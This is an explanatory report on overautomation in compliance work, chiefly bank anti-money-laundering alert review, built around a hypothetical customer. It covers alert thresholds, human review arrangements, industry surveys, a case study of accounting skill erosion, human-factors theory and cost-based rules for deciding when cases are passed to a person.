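# Overautomation in compliance workflows: which tasks should not be delegated to algorithms

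## Compliance workflows and how their decisions are automated

A compliance workflow is the series of steps an organisation takes to detect, investigate, decide and record matters of legal obligation. Banks use them to look for money laundering, credit bureaus to handle consumers' disputes about entries in their files, companies to answer people's requests to see or delete their personal data, online platforms to deal with users' complaints, and public agencies to check who qualifies for a benefit. Software can take over part of the work in each. Overautomation is delegating a task to software beyond the point where the labour saved is worth the errors and the loss of judgement.

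Financial crime compliance is better documented publicly than other kinds of compliance. A bank must know who its customers are, monitor their payments and report anything that looks suspicious. Each duty consists of smaller steps, which are easier to follow using a hypothetical customer as an example.

### One payment, step by step

Marek is a self-employed tiler in Ohio whose personal account receives about $4,000 a month. One Tuesday he receives $60,000 from a new sender, and by Friday he has sent $12,000 to each of four new recipients, one of them in Poland. The same transactions would appear if Marek were a money mule, meaning someone who passes the proceeds of crime through an account for others, or if he had sold his late mother's house and were dividing the money with his brother and three sisters.

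When Marek opened the account, the bank carried out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who he was and what risk he posed. Matching a passport to a name and a date of birth is mechanical, but deciding what to do when something does not fit takes judgement. If Marek traded through a company, US rules would generally oblige the bank to identify everyone who owns 25 per cent or more of it. But the bank could take the company's word for who those owners are until facts gave it reason to doubt (National Law Review, *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule*, 2026), so someone has to notice such facts.

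The payment to Poland also goes through sanctions screening, which compares names and payments with official lists of prohibited people and countries. Software computes how closely the sister's name resembles each listed name. If she shares a surname and an initial with a listed person, someone must use birth dates and addresses to determine whether they are the same person.

The next step is transaction monitoring, in which software scans payments for patterns that may indicate crime. US examiners check this work against *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual from the FFIEC, the council through which US banking supervisors agree on common standards. The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. Marek's transfers exceed a limit on payments to new payees, so the system raises an alert, which flags a transaction, customer or document that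 may need investigation. The software adds up the transfers, but a manager set the limit by judging what was normal for accounts like Marek's. People raise alerts too. A branch employee might notice that Marek is taking instructions over the phone while he makes the transfers, which no payment record would show.

The system gives the alert a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares it with a threshold, the score an alert or group of alerts must reach before a person investigates it. If the threshold is 0.80, Marek's alert goes to an analyst for triage. Whitmore (2026), a former financial crime director at the British bank NatWest, describes a common arrangement in which staff at levels 1 and 2 decide whether to close an alert or pass it on, and investigators at level 3 examine what remains. Many of the alerts that the first reviewers see are false positives, meaning that the activity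 turns out to be harmless. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that put the share of false positives above 95 per cent, though banks differ widely.

The analyst now needs evidence. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) lists several kinds: the rule or score behind the alert, the transactions around it, the customer's profile, the bank's policies and its guidance on known laundering patterns, and the record of earlier cases. Software can fetch all this quickly, but it probably won't mention that Marek's mother died. The analyst has to notice that the source of the $60,000 is unexplained, then ask Marek about it or look for a record of the house sale.

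Someone must then decide whether the activity is suspicious. The bank only has to know, suspect or have reason to suspect a crime, not prove one. The FFIEC manual calls the decision to report "an inherently subjective judgment" and gives property sales and inheritances as examples of legitimate events that set off alerts.

If doubts remain, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which financial firms must send to the authorities when they suspect that a transaction involves crime. In the United States, this duty generally starts at $5,000, and the bank has 30 days to file from when a review finds the activity suspicious, not from when the software flags it. The rules therefore already distinguish an alert from a suspicion. Filling in names, dates and amounts is mechanical, but the narrative has to explain what looks wrong. The bank may not tell Marek that it has reported him.

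Last, the bank decides whether to keep the customer. The FFIEC leaves this to each bank's standards, but expects senior management and legal staff to review accounts that attract repeated reports. Software can count the reports, but deciding whether to close the account requires judgement about the customer, the bank's exposure and sometimes whether the police may want it left open. A customer whose account is closed may never learn the reason.

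### Rules, learned models and AI agents

The simplest way to automate a step is with a fixed rule, such as an alert when a customer makes more than a set number of payments to new payees within a set number of days. Anyone can read such a rule and explain why it fired, but it is also easy to write badly. FFIEC describes a bank whose filter reacts only to cash above $10,000 in a day, the threshold above which banks must report cash to the government. That filter misses customers who deposit slightly less each time to avoid the report, a practice called structuring. Widening the rule catches more of them but also gives analysts many more false positives to review.

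A learned model takes its weights from past cases. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes one that the Singapore bank OCBC uses to find money mules. It combines about 280 measurements of each customer, such as how fast money leaves after it arrives, into an estimate of the probability that the customer is a mule. A second program calculates how much each measurement contributed to that estimate. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, turns the ten largest contributions into a short note for the analyst, who reviews every flagged customer before the bank acts.

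In live use, analysts confirmed 89 per cent of the alerts they reviewed, compared with 61 per cent under the bank's earlier rules, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Even the earlier rules produced a far lower share of false positives than the industry estimate of 95 per cent, at least for this type of crime at this bank.

AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to plan and carry out several steps with little human direction, can automate more of the workflow. A 2025 discussion paper by the consultancy EY describes agents that summarise a customer's history, answer the investigator's questions about transactions and draft the case narrative. The investigator still decides whether to file. EY, which offers this kind of work to banks, claims the agents save more than two hours per case, over half the time a case takes.

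The agent in *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real blockchain laundering incidents, works without a human investigator. It starts from a few clues and uses the result of each query to choose the next. It stops when it makes no further calls and submits its findings in a valid format, which does not show that it has looked far enough. In Marek's case, such an agent could trace all four transfers correctly and still close or escalate the file without anyone having asked about the house.

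### Who settles the case

The same technology can sit in very different relations to the people around it. Four arrangements cover most of them.

Sometimes software only assists the analyst. It collects Marek's account history, and the analyst reads it and decides. Whitmore observes that compliance managers worry far less about this use, since a person could gather the same information given enough time.

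Software may recommend what to do with an alert. Torres and colleagues' system proposes dismissing, monitoring or escalating it, cites the evidence, and lists what is missing. The system also tests its own proposal by altering a fact, such as removing one high-risk counterparty, and checking whether the recommendation and the reasons change as they should. Torres and colleagues tested it on synthetic data, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would perform in a working bank. If a proposal takes effect only after a person approves it, the workflow has a human in the loop.

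With a human on the loop, software acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The OCC, which supervises US national banks, accepted a plan of this kind in *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019). A bank proposed to file SARs on structuring directly from alerts, with software-written narratives and no prior investigation. A person would instead handle customers with an earlier SAR, an alert of another type, or transfers to or from certain high-risk countries around the same time. Staff would check a sample of the reports after filing.

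The OCC reasoned that transaction amounts and frequencies can give an objective reason to suspect structuring, but that a departure from a customer's usual activity might require manual review. Marek's alert concerns such a departure. The plan also automated only the filing of reports, not the closing of alerts, so a mistaken alert would at least produce a report that somebody could read.

Finally, software may act alone, settling cases that nobody reviews. Whitmore notes that some firms use learned models to close obvious false positives. Such a model is supervised if staff regularly reopen a sample of the closed alerts, but it acts alone if they never do, even if the procedure manual calls it supervised.

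### Cases that no person sees

A single workflow can contain several of these arrangements, and nobody may have chosen the one that handles the most cases. At OCBC, a person reviews every flagged customer, but the model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week and analysts can investigate only about 100. A threshold of 0.8 produces a queue of roughly that size. The software alone therefore determines that nothing happens in at least 99.5 per cent of cases.

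Zhang and colleagues reasonably chose a threshold of 0.8 because it gave the best balance on their test measure between catching mules and avoiding false positives. They also adjusted the scores where necessary so that 0.8 would correspond to about an 80 per cent chance that the customer is a mule. If the adjustment works, a customer who scores 0.75 is probably a mule, but no analyst opens the case because the score is below the threshold. Some other control may catch the customer. The 89 per cent success rate excludes such misses because it is based only on alerts that analysts reviewed.

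Missed cases can also enter the model's training data. To make that data more realistic, the team added customers from the unlabelled population as examples of non-mules, which mislabelled any undetected mules among them.

If Marek had scored 0.79 at a bank with the same threshold, no employee would have judged whether he was honest. The threshold would have settled his case, and a manager would have set it, perhaps a year earlier, to control the length of the queue. FFIEC tells US examiners that banks should not fit the volume of alerts solely to the staff they have, which suggests that banks are often tempted to do so. Removing the threshold would not solve the problem. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) considers a hypothetical load of about 533,000 rule-based alerts a day. At its assumed 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift, clearing them would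 take nearly 30,000 analysts. A real team would review only some of the alerts, so most cases would be decided by which ones it happened to pick.

Suppression rules also work silently. Suppose an analyst correctly accepts Marek's explanation about an inheritance, and the bank's software then mutes similar alerts on his account for a year. If a criminal recruits him in the third month, the software will mute similar alerts about the new payments because of that earlier decision. A default can also decide an alert without a reviewer, for example by closing it automatically after 60 days.

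In some designs, the cut-off changes over time. Zhong (2026), in *AI-Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation in the Compliance Technology Field*, proposes a controller that adjusts it as error rates, delays and backlogs change, so two identical customers could be treated differently at quiet and busy times. Zhong's examples are illustrations without data, and they contradict each other. In one, a sanctions match with a confidence below 0.90 goes to a person. In another, a similarity score of 0.86, also below a cut-off of 0.90, leads to automatic approval. In a live system, an error like this would reverse which customers get a human reviewer, while each case record would still look orderly.

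Supervisors accept that banks will not look at everything. An official of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank supervisor, said in discussing October 2025 guidance that banks need not search manually "if it doesn't pop up on your automated system" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). In that guidance, FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that receives SARs, also confirmed that a bank has no duty to document a decision not to file one. A case closed after review may therefore leave little record, and a case below the threshold may leave only a score. To find out what the software misses, a bank has to investigate a random sample of the cases the software did not escalate. This is called below-threshold sampling.

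### Overautomation and its opposite

Software can settle many cases without human review and still not be overautomated. The definition calls for a comparison, and the figures for it are usually incomplete. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a 2020 test at the Norwegian bank DNB in which a machine-learning model cut manual reviews by 51 per cent and detected 80 per cent of suspicious cases. Whether that is a good result depends on what was in the 20 per cent it missed, whether analysts would have caught those cases, and what they did with the hours they gained. Those hours are easy to count, but missed cases go unnoticed unless someone samples for them, and a loss of judgement among staff who no longer handle ordinary cases may take years to appear. A firm that compares only what it has measured will therefore tend to automate too much.

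The opposite mistake is to leave people with work that software does better, such as comparing thousands of names with a sanctions list, totalling transfers over 90 days and copying account histories into a case file. An analyst who spends the morning on these tasks has less time to ask Marek where the money came from. US policy now discourages this kind of waste. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that serves the Treasury's aim of letting firms give less attention to lower risks, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026). To do that, a firm must first rank its customers by risk, which requires another cut-off. The same bank can easily make both mistakes, with analysts retyping payment records while nearly everything else is decided by a threshold that nobody has reviewed since it was installed.

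## Why firms automate compliance work: surveys and workplace studies

Surveys consistently show that most financial firms now use AI and that very few report letting it make decisions alone. These surveys rely on firms' own accounts and don't measure the quality of the resulting decisions. A few researchers have asked staff in their workplaces how automation affected their work, and their findings are more troubling than the survey results.

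### How much firms report handing over

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, draws on a survey of 352 financial firms, along with AI vendors and regulators, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms, 203 were fintechs (technology companies that offer financial services) and 149 were traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. Active use of AI agents was reported by 52 per cent of firms, but more than half of those were only running pilots, and just 23 per cent of all firms were at a more mature stage. Cambridge Judge Business School's news item, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the whole 52 per cent as "already experimenting", which is a much weaker claim than active use.

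The 52 per cent also covers agents anywhere in a firm, including those that write software or answer customers, so it does not measure how many investigate alerts. Fraud detection was the most common use of AI in risk and compliance, with 57 per cent of firms at least piloting it, while 79 per cent were at least piloting AI to automate internal processes. Over a third of the firms had 50 or fewer employees. The Centre warns that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond.

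The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, surveyed 118 firms about their use of AI and how far it makes decisions. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75 per cent of the firms reported using AI. Of the uses they listed, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making. In about a quarter of those, the software could make a range of decisions but had to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Firms classed only 2 per cent of all uses as fully autonomous.

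A newer edition of the Bank of England and FCA survey came out on 26 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 86 per cent used AI, though most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80 per cent had deployed agents. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that most of these agents recommend an action and leave people to decide and carry it out. Two per cent of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments, even counting deployments still being planned.

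The first figure of 2 per cent is a share of uses and the second is a share of firms, perhaps two out of 105, so the match between them does not prove that nothing changed in two years. A bank with 50 uses of AI, one of them autonomous, would barely affect the first figure but would count in full towards the second. Counting firms also gives a small lender the same weight as a large bank, although the ten largest users accounted for 43 per cent of all the AI systems in the 2026 survey. The mix of respondents and the scope of the questions also changed between the surveys, so the rise from 75 to 86 per cent should be read with caution too.

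Other surveys give very different adoption rates. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which 21 per cent of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* covers a 2026 study by Finastra, which sells software to banks, in which 99 per cent of UK financial firms used it. Both figures could be right, since the government's survey includes property firms, and across the economy large firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. But the wide range lets anyone arguing that a bank is falling behind its rivals choose a figure that supports the claim.

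The word "decision" is a bigger problem than the totals. A manager at OCBC could truthfully answer that software recommends and people decide, since an analyst reviews every customer the model flags. But nobody opens the cases below the threshold, and few respondents would count those as decisions. "Recommends" is equally vague, because it applies whether an analyst rewrites half of the software's proposals or accepts each one in ten seconds.

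Respondents may not know the answer anyway. In the 2024 survey, 46 per cent of firms only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought it from outside suppliers. These suppliers provided 64 per cent of the AI uses in risk and compliance, among the highest shares of any business area.

### What firms hope to gain

Manual alert review works badly enough that wanting to automate it is reasonable. Suppose an analyst spends 20 minutes on each alert and clears 18 a day. If 95 per cent of alerts are false positives, as the industry estimates quoted earlier suggest, fewer than one of the 18 is real on average. An analyst who has just closed 17 harmless alerts will expect the last one to be harmless too, while a colleague who sees it fresh may read it differently. As the queue grows, a money mule's account stays open because nobody has reached the file. Software doesn't get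 tired and applies the same test to every alert, but it also repeats any mistake in that test.

BCG's *How Retail Banks Can Put Agentic AI to Work* describes labour-intensive checks as a lasting source of cost and delay that brings no matching improvement in compliance. BCG would have agents do the routine work while staff concentrate on exceptions and judgement, which is sensible provided the software can identify the exceptions. BCG also claims that agents could raise banks' profitability by 30 per cent, but it advises banks on projects like these, so that figure should be treated with the same caution as any seller's forecast.

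In the 2024 UK survey, firms rated anti-money-laundering and fraud work among the areas where AI already helped most, but they expected the largest increases over the next three years to be in efficiency, productivity and savings. Firms scored these benefits themselves, on a scale from 1 to 5. Many are automating on expectations they can't yet check. The Cambridge Centre found that 55 per cent of firms, and 76 per cent of large institutions, had difficulty measuring the value of their AI. Some 40 per cent of firms reported higher profits from it, and 43 per cent reported no change.

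The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants reported that second-line functions, the risk and compliance staff who check the work of the business units, remained cautious about AI and could delay projects. They disagreed about whether this level of caution was right. Several wanted to rely more on testing and monitoring whole systems, because AI agents make it harder to keep a person in the loop. Relying more on monitoring may be unavoidable at high volumes, but a person who monitors error rates no longer reads the cases, and the two jobs require different skills.

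### Job cuts and the price of a reviewer

In May 2026, Standard Chartered announced plans to cut more than 15 per cent of its corporate function roles by 2030 as it adopted AI. *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, a Bloomberg article in The Business Times, reported that HSBC was considering about 20,000 job cuts on the assumption that AI would let it shrink its middle and back offices. Nordea planned to cut as many as 1,500 jobs. Compliance staff usually work in corporate functions or in the middle and back offices, but none of these figures is specific to compliance jobs.

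Automation appeals to banks because it could reduce a large payroll. In McKinsey's *The paradigm shift*, a partner at the consultancy estimates that 50 to 60 per cent of a bank's staff work in operations. It is less clear whether AI can replace many of them. The head of a Danish finance union told Bloomberg she saw no link between Nordea's plan and what AI could actually do. An analyst at the research firm Forrester said productivity statistics did not yet show the boom that large-scale replacement would require. The union has members to protect, but the analyst's objection is harder to dismiss. If a bank commits to the savings before it knows what the software can do, and the software falls short, the remaining staff will each have more cases, and the quickest way to cut the queue will be to raise an alert threshold.

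Human reviewers become a target for savings even where AI agents work well, because review can be the largest running cost. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running cost of an agent that handles a customer-service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text by which AI suppliers charge, make up 20 to 25 per cent. On those figures, halving the number of reviews would save about 36 per cent of the variable cost, while halving the token bill would save about 11 per cent.

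People have since quoted the figure with more confidence than McKinsey's evidence supports. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, writes in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that McKinsey "found" it. McKinsey presents it as a pattern that occurs "frequently", without giving a sample, naming a bank or describing a method. The figure also concerns customer service. McKinsey's closest example to compliance is customer onboarding, where it would expect risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of runs.

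In an illustrative McKinsey example, the cost of opening an account falls from between $50 and $150 to between $10 and $30 when AI agents do most of the work and two to four teams of people oversee them. A bank in the middle of both ranges would save $80 per customer with its reviewers still in place. Even if human review accounts for most of the remaining $20, removing it would save less than $20, because the agents cost money too. If the example is roughly right, firms can get most of the savings without cutting human oversight, and cutting it would put judgement at risk for a much smaller gain.

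McKinsey advises firms to redesign workflows so that fewer cases need costly human intervention. A bank could do that by fixing a confusing form so that fewer customers fill it in wrongly, or by narrowing the definition of an exception. Both changes lower the cost of oversight and would look the same in a budget report. Budgets are already under strain. McKinsey Quarterly's *Is that AI agent worth it?* cites a survey in which 93 per cent of respondents had overspent on AI. Pan proposes putting reviewers where they change the outcome and collecting evidence on where that is. His employer sells to firms that build agents, but the proposal is sound, and it would sometimes lead a bank to add reviewers.

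### An accounting firm loses its software

In the Cambridge study, 60 per cent of traditional institutions counted the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting" among the main risks, compared with 42 per cent of regulators. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is the best source for a close look at how forgetting happens. It is a study of an accounting firm of nearly 1,000 employees in northern Europe, under the pseudonym AccComp. The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020: 13 accountants and managers at the firm, two executives at its software supplier and one expert from the national accounting association.

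AccComp kept records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, and reported on them to the tax office. This is compliance work, and the accountants were legally responsible for the results. The difficult part is depreciation, the yearly reduction in an asset's recorded value. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules let it deduct a quarter of the remaining value each year. After two years the machine is worth €80,000 in the accounts and €56,250 for tax, a difference of €23,750. Someone has to track this difference for every asset, every year, or the balance sheet will eventually stop making sense.

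From 2008, AccComp's accountants used a specialised program for this work. They entered the price and chose a depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest and produced a finished tax report. Errors that had been frequent disappeared, queries from the tax office dwindled and the accountants had more time for other work. The program provided explanations of its calculations, and the supplier offered training. AccComp also appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others.

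Staff gradually stopped using these safeguards and rarely opened the explanations. One accountant stopped paying attention during internal training because they felt the program already covered everything, and another copied its suggested replies when the tax office asked questions. Managers encouraged training but didn't require it, and they never tested anyone's knowledge. Nobody had a reason to worry because the reports were always right.

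In 2015 AccComp replaced the program with a general accounting system, because management wanted one platform for everything. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the work in Excel. The colleague who had kept up with the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been recording the depreciation differences. One accountant explained that they hadn't known the old program did this, or that anyone needed to. AccComp had to call in consultants from the former supplier, who traced the differences and corrected the reports.

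Recovery took a long time. The accountants studied old client files and extracted spreadsheets from the retired program to work out how it had calculated its figures. They read tax law and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote their own instructions. Management organised workshops around real cases and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 skills were clearly improving. AccComp then began automating some of the repetitive steps again, but it expected the team to understand the work and ask the team leader for help only when stuck.

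Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied only one firm, AccComp, and arrived after the program had gone, so they had no earlier test of anyone's skill and relied on what people remembered. Two of the accountants they interviewed had joined around or after the time the program arrived, and may never have learned the harder parts of the work. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, an earlier account by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), reports that AccComp used the program for over a decade, but the later paper reports seven years, so the case is a poor guide to how fast skills fade. The wrong balance sheets are firmer evidence than the recollections because people outside the firm noticed them.

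AccComp may not have automated too much. For seven years the program never failed, and the firm got accurate reports with less work. The trouble came when AccComp removed the program without knowing everything it did. Listing its functions would have taken little effort and might have prevented the error with the depreciation differences. But only someone who still understood the task could have written that list, and by 2015 AccComp had very few such people.

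Other research on skill is mixed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) cite studies in which auditors who relied on decision software for years came to know less about their subject and about how to do the work. They also cite research that found no such loss among users of company-wide planning systems, and a study in which employees who knew less about the task made up for it by knowing more about the software. Knowledge of the software is useful as long as the firm keeps it and its output is correct. Training is the usual remedy, but *Professional Training as a Mechanism of Cognitive Governance in Digital Transformation* (Gritta, Hysa and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of Italian accounting firms, notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to its role.

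A bank that automates its alert reviews might take much longer than AccComp to discover the same problem. AccComp heard from its clients and the tax office within months because two sets of figures disagreed. When a bank wrongly closes an alert on a money mule, the mule will not complain, and the authorities never receive the report that might have prompted them to inquire about the case.

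## Theories of which tasks to delegate

Long before banks began automating alerts, engineers had to decide how much of a chemical plant or cockpit to automate. Their field, human factors, studies how people work with equipment. One of its oldest findings, that automating part of a job changes the part left to people, would have been useful to AccComp.

### Four functions in one task

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They ask how far to automate each function separately, on a scale from a person doing everything to software acting without consulting anyone.

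In Marek's case, fetching his account history is acquisition, calculating the score of 0.83 is analysis, closing or escalating the alert is the choice, and filing a SAR is the action. The agents that EY describes automate most of the acquisition and analysis and leave the choice to an investigator. The structuring plan that the OCC accepted did automate all four stages, but only for one narrow pattern. Whether a person still makes the choice matters most, and a bank's claim that its alert handling is "80 per cent automated" doesn't show that.

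Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design first by its effect on the people who still work with it: their workload, their understanding of what is happening, their complacency and their skill. They would then consider the software's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. A business case based on hours saved does not start with the effect on these workers.

The model is better for describing a design than for predicting how people will behave in it. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher Kaber, agreed that models of this type may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do. A bank can use the four functions to record what it has delegated, but it has to watch its analysts to learn whether they still think about the choice that is nominally theirs.

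### What remains for the person

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In the process plants she wrote about, operators had to take over when something went wrong. The work then demanded more skill than usual, but the operators were out of practice. Manual skill fades without use, and knowledge of how a plant behaves comes only from running it and seeing the results. She suspected that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which their successors would never have.

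Suppose 17 of a bank's 18 alerts are harmless, and its software closes those and passes only the difficult one to an analyst. This saves expensive analysts' time, but it also removes the cases that taught them what a tiler's account, a house sale or a divided inheritance normally looks like. A trainee who has never seen an ordinary inheritance has nothing to compare a difficult one with.

Asking the analyst to monitor the software instead doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Analysts also can't check how a model weighs facts as it happens, because banks install models to weigh more facts than a person can. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.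 Bainbridge argues that if people must check decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even where another method would work better.

Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to compliance. A plant operator may have seconds to act, whereas an analyst usually has days, and Bainbridge thought that people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Her point about practice still applies, and the problem may be worse in compliance, because a plant operator's mistakes usually show on the instruments, while a wrongly closed alert is rarely discovered.

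Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training. That is awkward for a bank whose savings depend on having fewer trained people. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her argument to training, procedures and design, each of which can worsen the problem it is meant to reduce. Bainbridge had already noticed that firms train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

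### Judgements hidden in code

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards, and a task may involve either. A rule, such as the $10,000 limit for reporting cash, is specified in advance, while a standard, such as the duty to report suspicions, leaves much of the content to whoever applies it. Rules are easy to apply but also easy to evade through structuring, as when a customer deposits $9,900 at a time. A standard also covers those deposits, but two analysts may apply it differently.

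Software can apply a rule as written. Before it can apply a standard, somebody has to convert the standard into something it can calculate, such as a score above 0.80. That conversion is a judgement made once for all customers, without the facts of any individual case. When a model learns the rule from data, nobody writes the rule down.

*Towards Adaptive Compliance* (García-Galán, Pasquale and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from HIPAA, the US law on health information. HIPAA requires procedures that log users off after a predetermined period of inactivity, but it doesn't specify how long that period should be. A programmer might comply by ending each session after five minutes, which may be too short for a nurse who often turns away from the screen to a patient and too long for a terminal in a public corridor. Once the number is in the code, it looks like a legal requirement, and an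 auditor can confirm that every session ended on time without anyone asking whether five minutes was appropriate.

*Technologies of Compliance*, a 2010 Texas Law Review article by law professor Kenneth Bamberger, examines the same problem in risk-management software. When programmers turn legal duties into code, they make judgements about risk that managers and regulators may never see. Bradley reviewed the article before publication in *Better (or Worse?) Risk Management Through Technology* (2009), while governments were still responding to the financial crisis. She observed that much of the public debate assumed a few new institutions and rules could make a significant difference. Bamberger's work showed the need to examine private and obscure technologies as well.

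Firms can automate some standards as well as rules, because some standards convert well into rules for a narrow set of facts, as in the structuring plan that the OCC accepted. But no list of facts would cover every honest way for a tiler to receive $60,000. A bank that automates the judgement of whether the money was received honestly has replaced the legal standard with its own rule, and someone accountable for the standard should at least approve the replacement.

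### The price of a review

None of this tells a bank how many alerts people should read. That depends on cost, and a simple rule gives a first answer. Suppose the software would otherwise close an alert. Let p be the chance that the alert is reportable, M the cost of missing it, c the chance that a reviewer who reads it will catch it, and R the cost of the review. Reading the alert avoids an expected loss of p × c × M, so review pays when:

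p × c × M > R, or equivalently p > R ÷ (c × M)

For example, a review might cost $50 and catch 80 per cent of reportable cases. If a miss costs $50,000, a person should read any alert with more than a 0.125 per cent chance (one in 800) of being reportable. If a miss costs $1,000, the cut-off is 6.25 per cent (one in 16).

These amounts are illustrative. A bank knows R from its payroll, but M includes fines that may arrive years later and harm to crime victims who are not its customers. A bank that counts only the losses in its own accounts will therefore set M too low and automate too much. If a miss costs $50,000 but the bank assumes $1,000, it will leave unread an alert with a 1 per cent chance of being reportable, saving $50 but adding $400 in expected losses. Over 10,000 such alerts, it saves $500,000 at an expected cost of $4 million.

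The same arithmetic gives an odd result for OCBC's threshold of 0.8. With R at $50 and c at 0.8, ignoring every case below an 80 per cent probability makes sense only if a missed mule costs less than about $78. OCBC presumably doesn't think the cost is that low. Its analysts already have a full queue, so reading one more case displaces another. But if a missed mule did cost $50,000, reading a case just under the threshold would avoid about $32,000 in expected losses, minus whatever other controls would have caught. A bank in that position should consider hiring more analysts before it adjusts the model.

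The other two quantities are uncertain too. A firm knows p only for alerts that somebody reads. If one in 800 of the alerts that software closes is reportable, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of reportable alerts will find, on average, one in every 1,000 they sample. They will find none in about four out of five samples of 200, so finding none in a sample of that size is poor evidence that the software misses little.

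A firm can test its assumed catch rate, c, by planting known cases in the queue. Bainbridge's argument implies that c will fall as analysts lose practice. If it drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the cut-off for a $50,000 miss rises from 0.125 to 0.5 per cent, and the rule justifies fewer reviews. A bank that fails to keep its analysts in practice can therefore find that the calculation favours removing them.

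The rule also applies if the software would freeze Marek's account rather than close the alert. In that case, p is the chance that the freeze is a mistake, and M is the harm a mistaken freeze does. Marek bears most of that harm, so the bank can easily leave it out of the calculation.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Machine-learning researchers have developed ways to apply this reasoning case by case. In the simplest form of deferral, the software decides a case if its confidence exceeds a cut-off and otherwise passes it to a person. A more elaborate approach, called learning to defer, also estimates how likely the person is to be right about that case. The software passes the case on when the person's expected error, plus the cost of their time, is lower than the software's expected error. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) lists several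 such methods, including one that divides cases among several experts with limited workloads. All of these methods require the firm to set a cost for each kind of mistake, so a firm that sets M too low will also defer too rarely.

They also fail when the software is confidently wrong. Cho and Sun had one language model answer questions about companies' financial reports while a second, stronger model scored each answer from 0 to 1 and suggested corrections, for up to ten rounds. Even when they released an answer only after five consecutive scores of 0.95 or more, 5.72 per cent of the released answers were wrong. On a harder set of questions, 24.68 per cent of the answers that reached 0.90 only after revision were wrong, compared with 13.46 per cent of those that reached it in the first round.

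Missing context causes a different kind of failure. Software that has Marek's complete payment history, but no record of his mother's death, might estimate a 97 per cent chance that he is a mule, and that could be fair on the evidence it has. A confidence score reflects only the facts in the file, so it can be high even when a decisive fact is missing. Deferral helps only if the person who receives the case can find out more. An analyst who is not allowed to contact Marek or search property records has the same incomplete file as the software.

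Some questions have no agreed answer. Cho and Sun excluded 377 questions whose answers they could not reliably determine. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a bank has to decide its unclear cases, and the FFIEC manual describes the decision to file a SAR as subjective. If two competent analysts would disagree about a case and the training data records only one opinion, the software may learn to classify it with high confidence. Such disagreement would be a good reason to defer, but a bank can detect it only by paying two people to read the same files.

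### How many expert evaluations a firm needs

Most of Cho and Sun's work concerns how much expert checking a firm should do before it lets an AI system handle a recurring task without review. In their method, the firm first chooses a maximum error rate among released answers, such as 5 per cent, and a level of confidence that the true rate is below it, such as 90 per cent. The firm then tests several combinations of a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds on pilot tasks. Experts judge whether each answer that passes is right or wrong.

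For each setting, a statistical test calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were 5 per cent or higher. Testing many settings makes it more likely that a bad setting will pass by luck, so the method makes each test stricter. The firm then uses the passing setting that releases the most answers, or leaves all the work to people if none passes.

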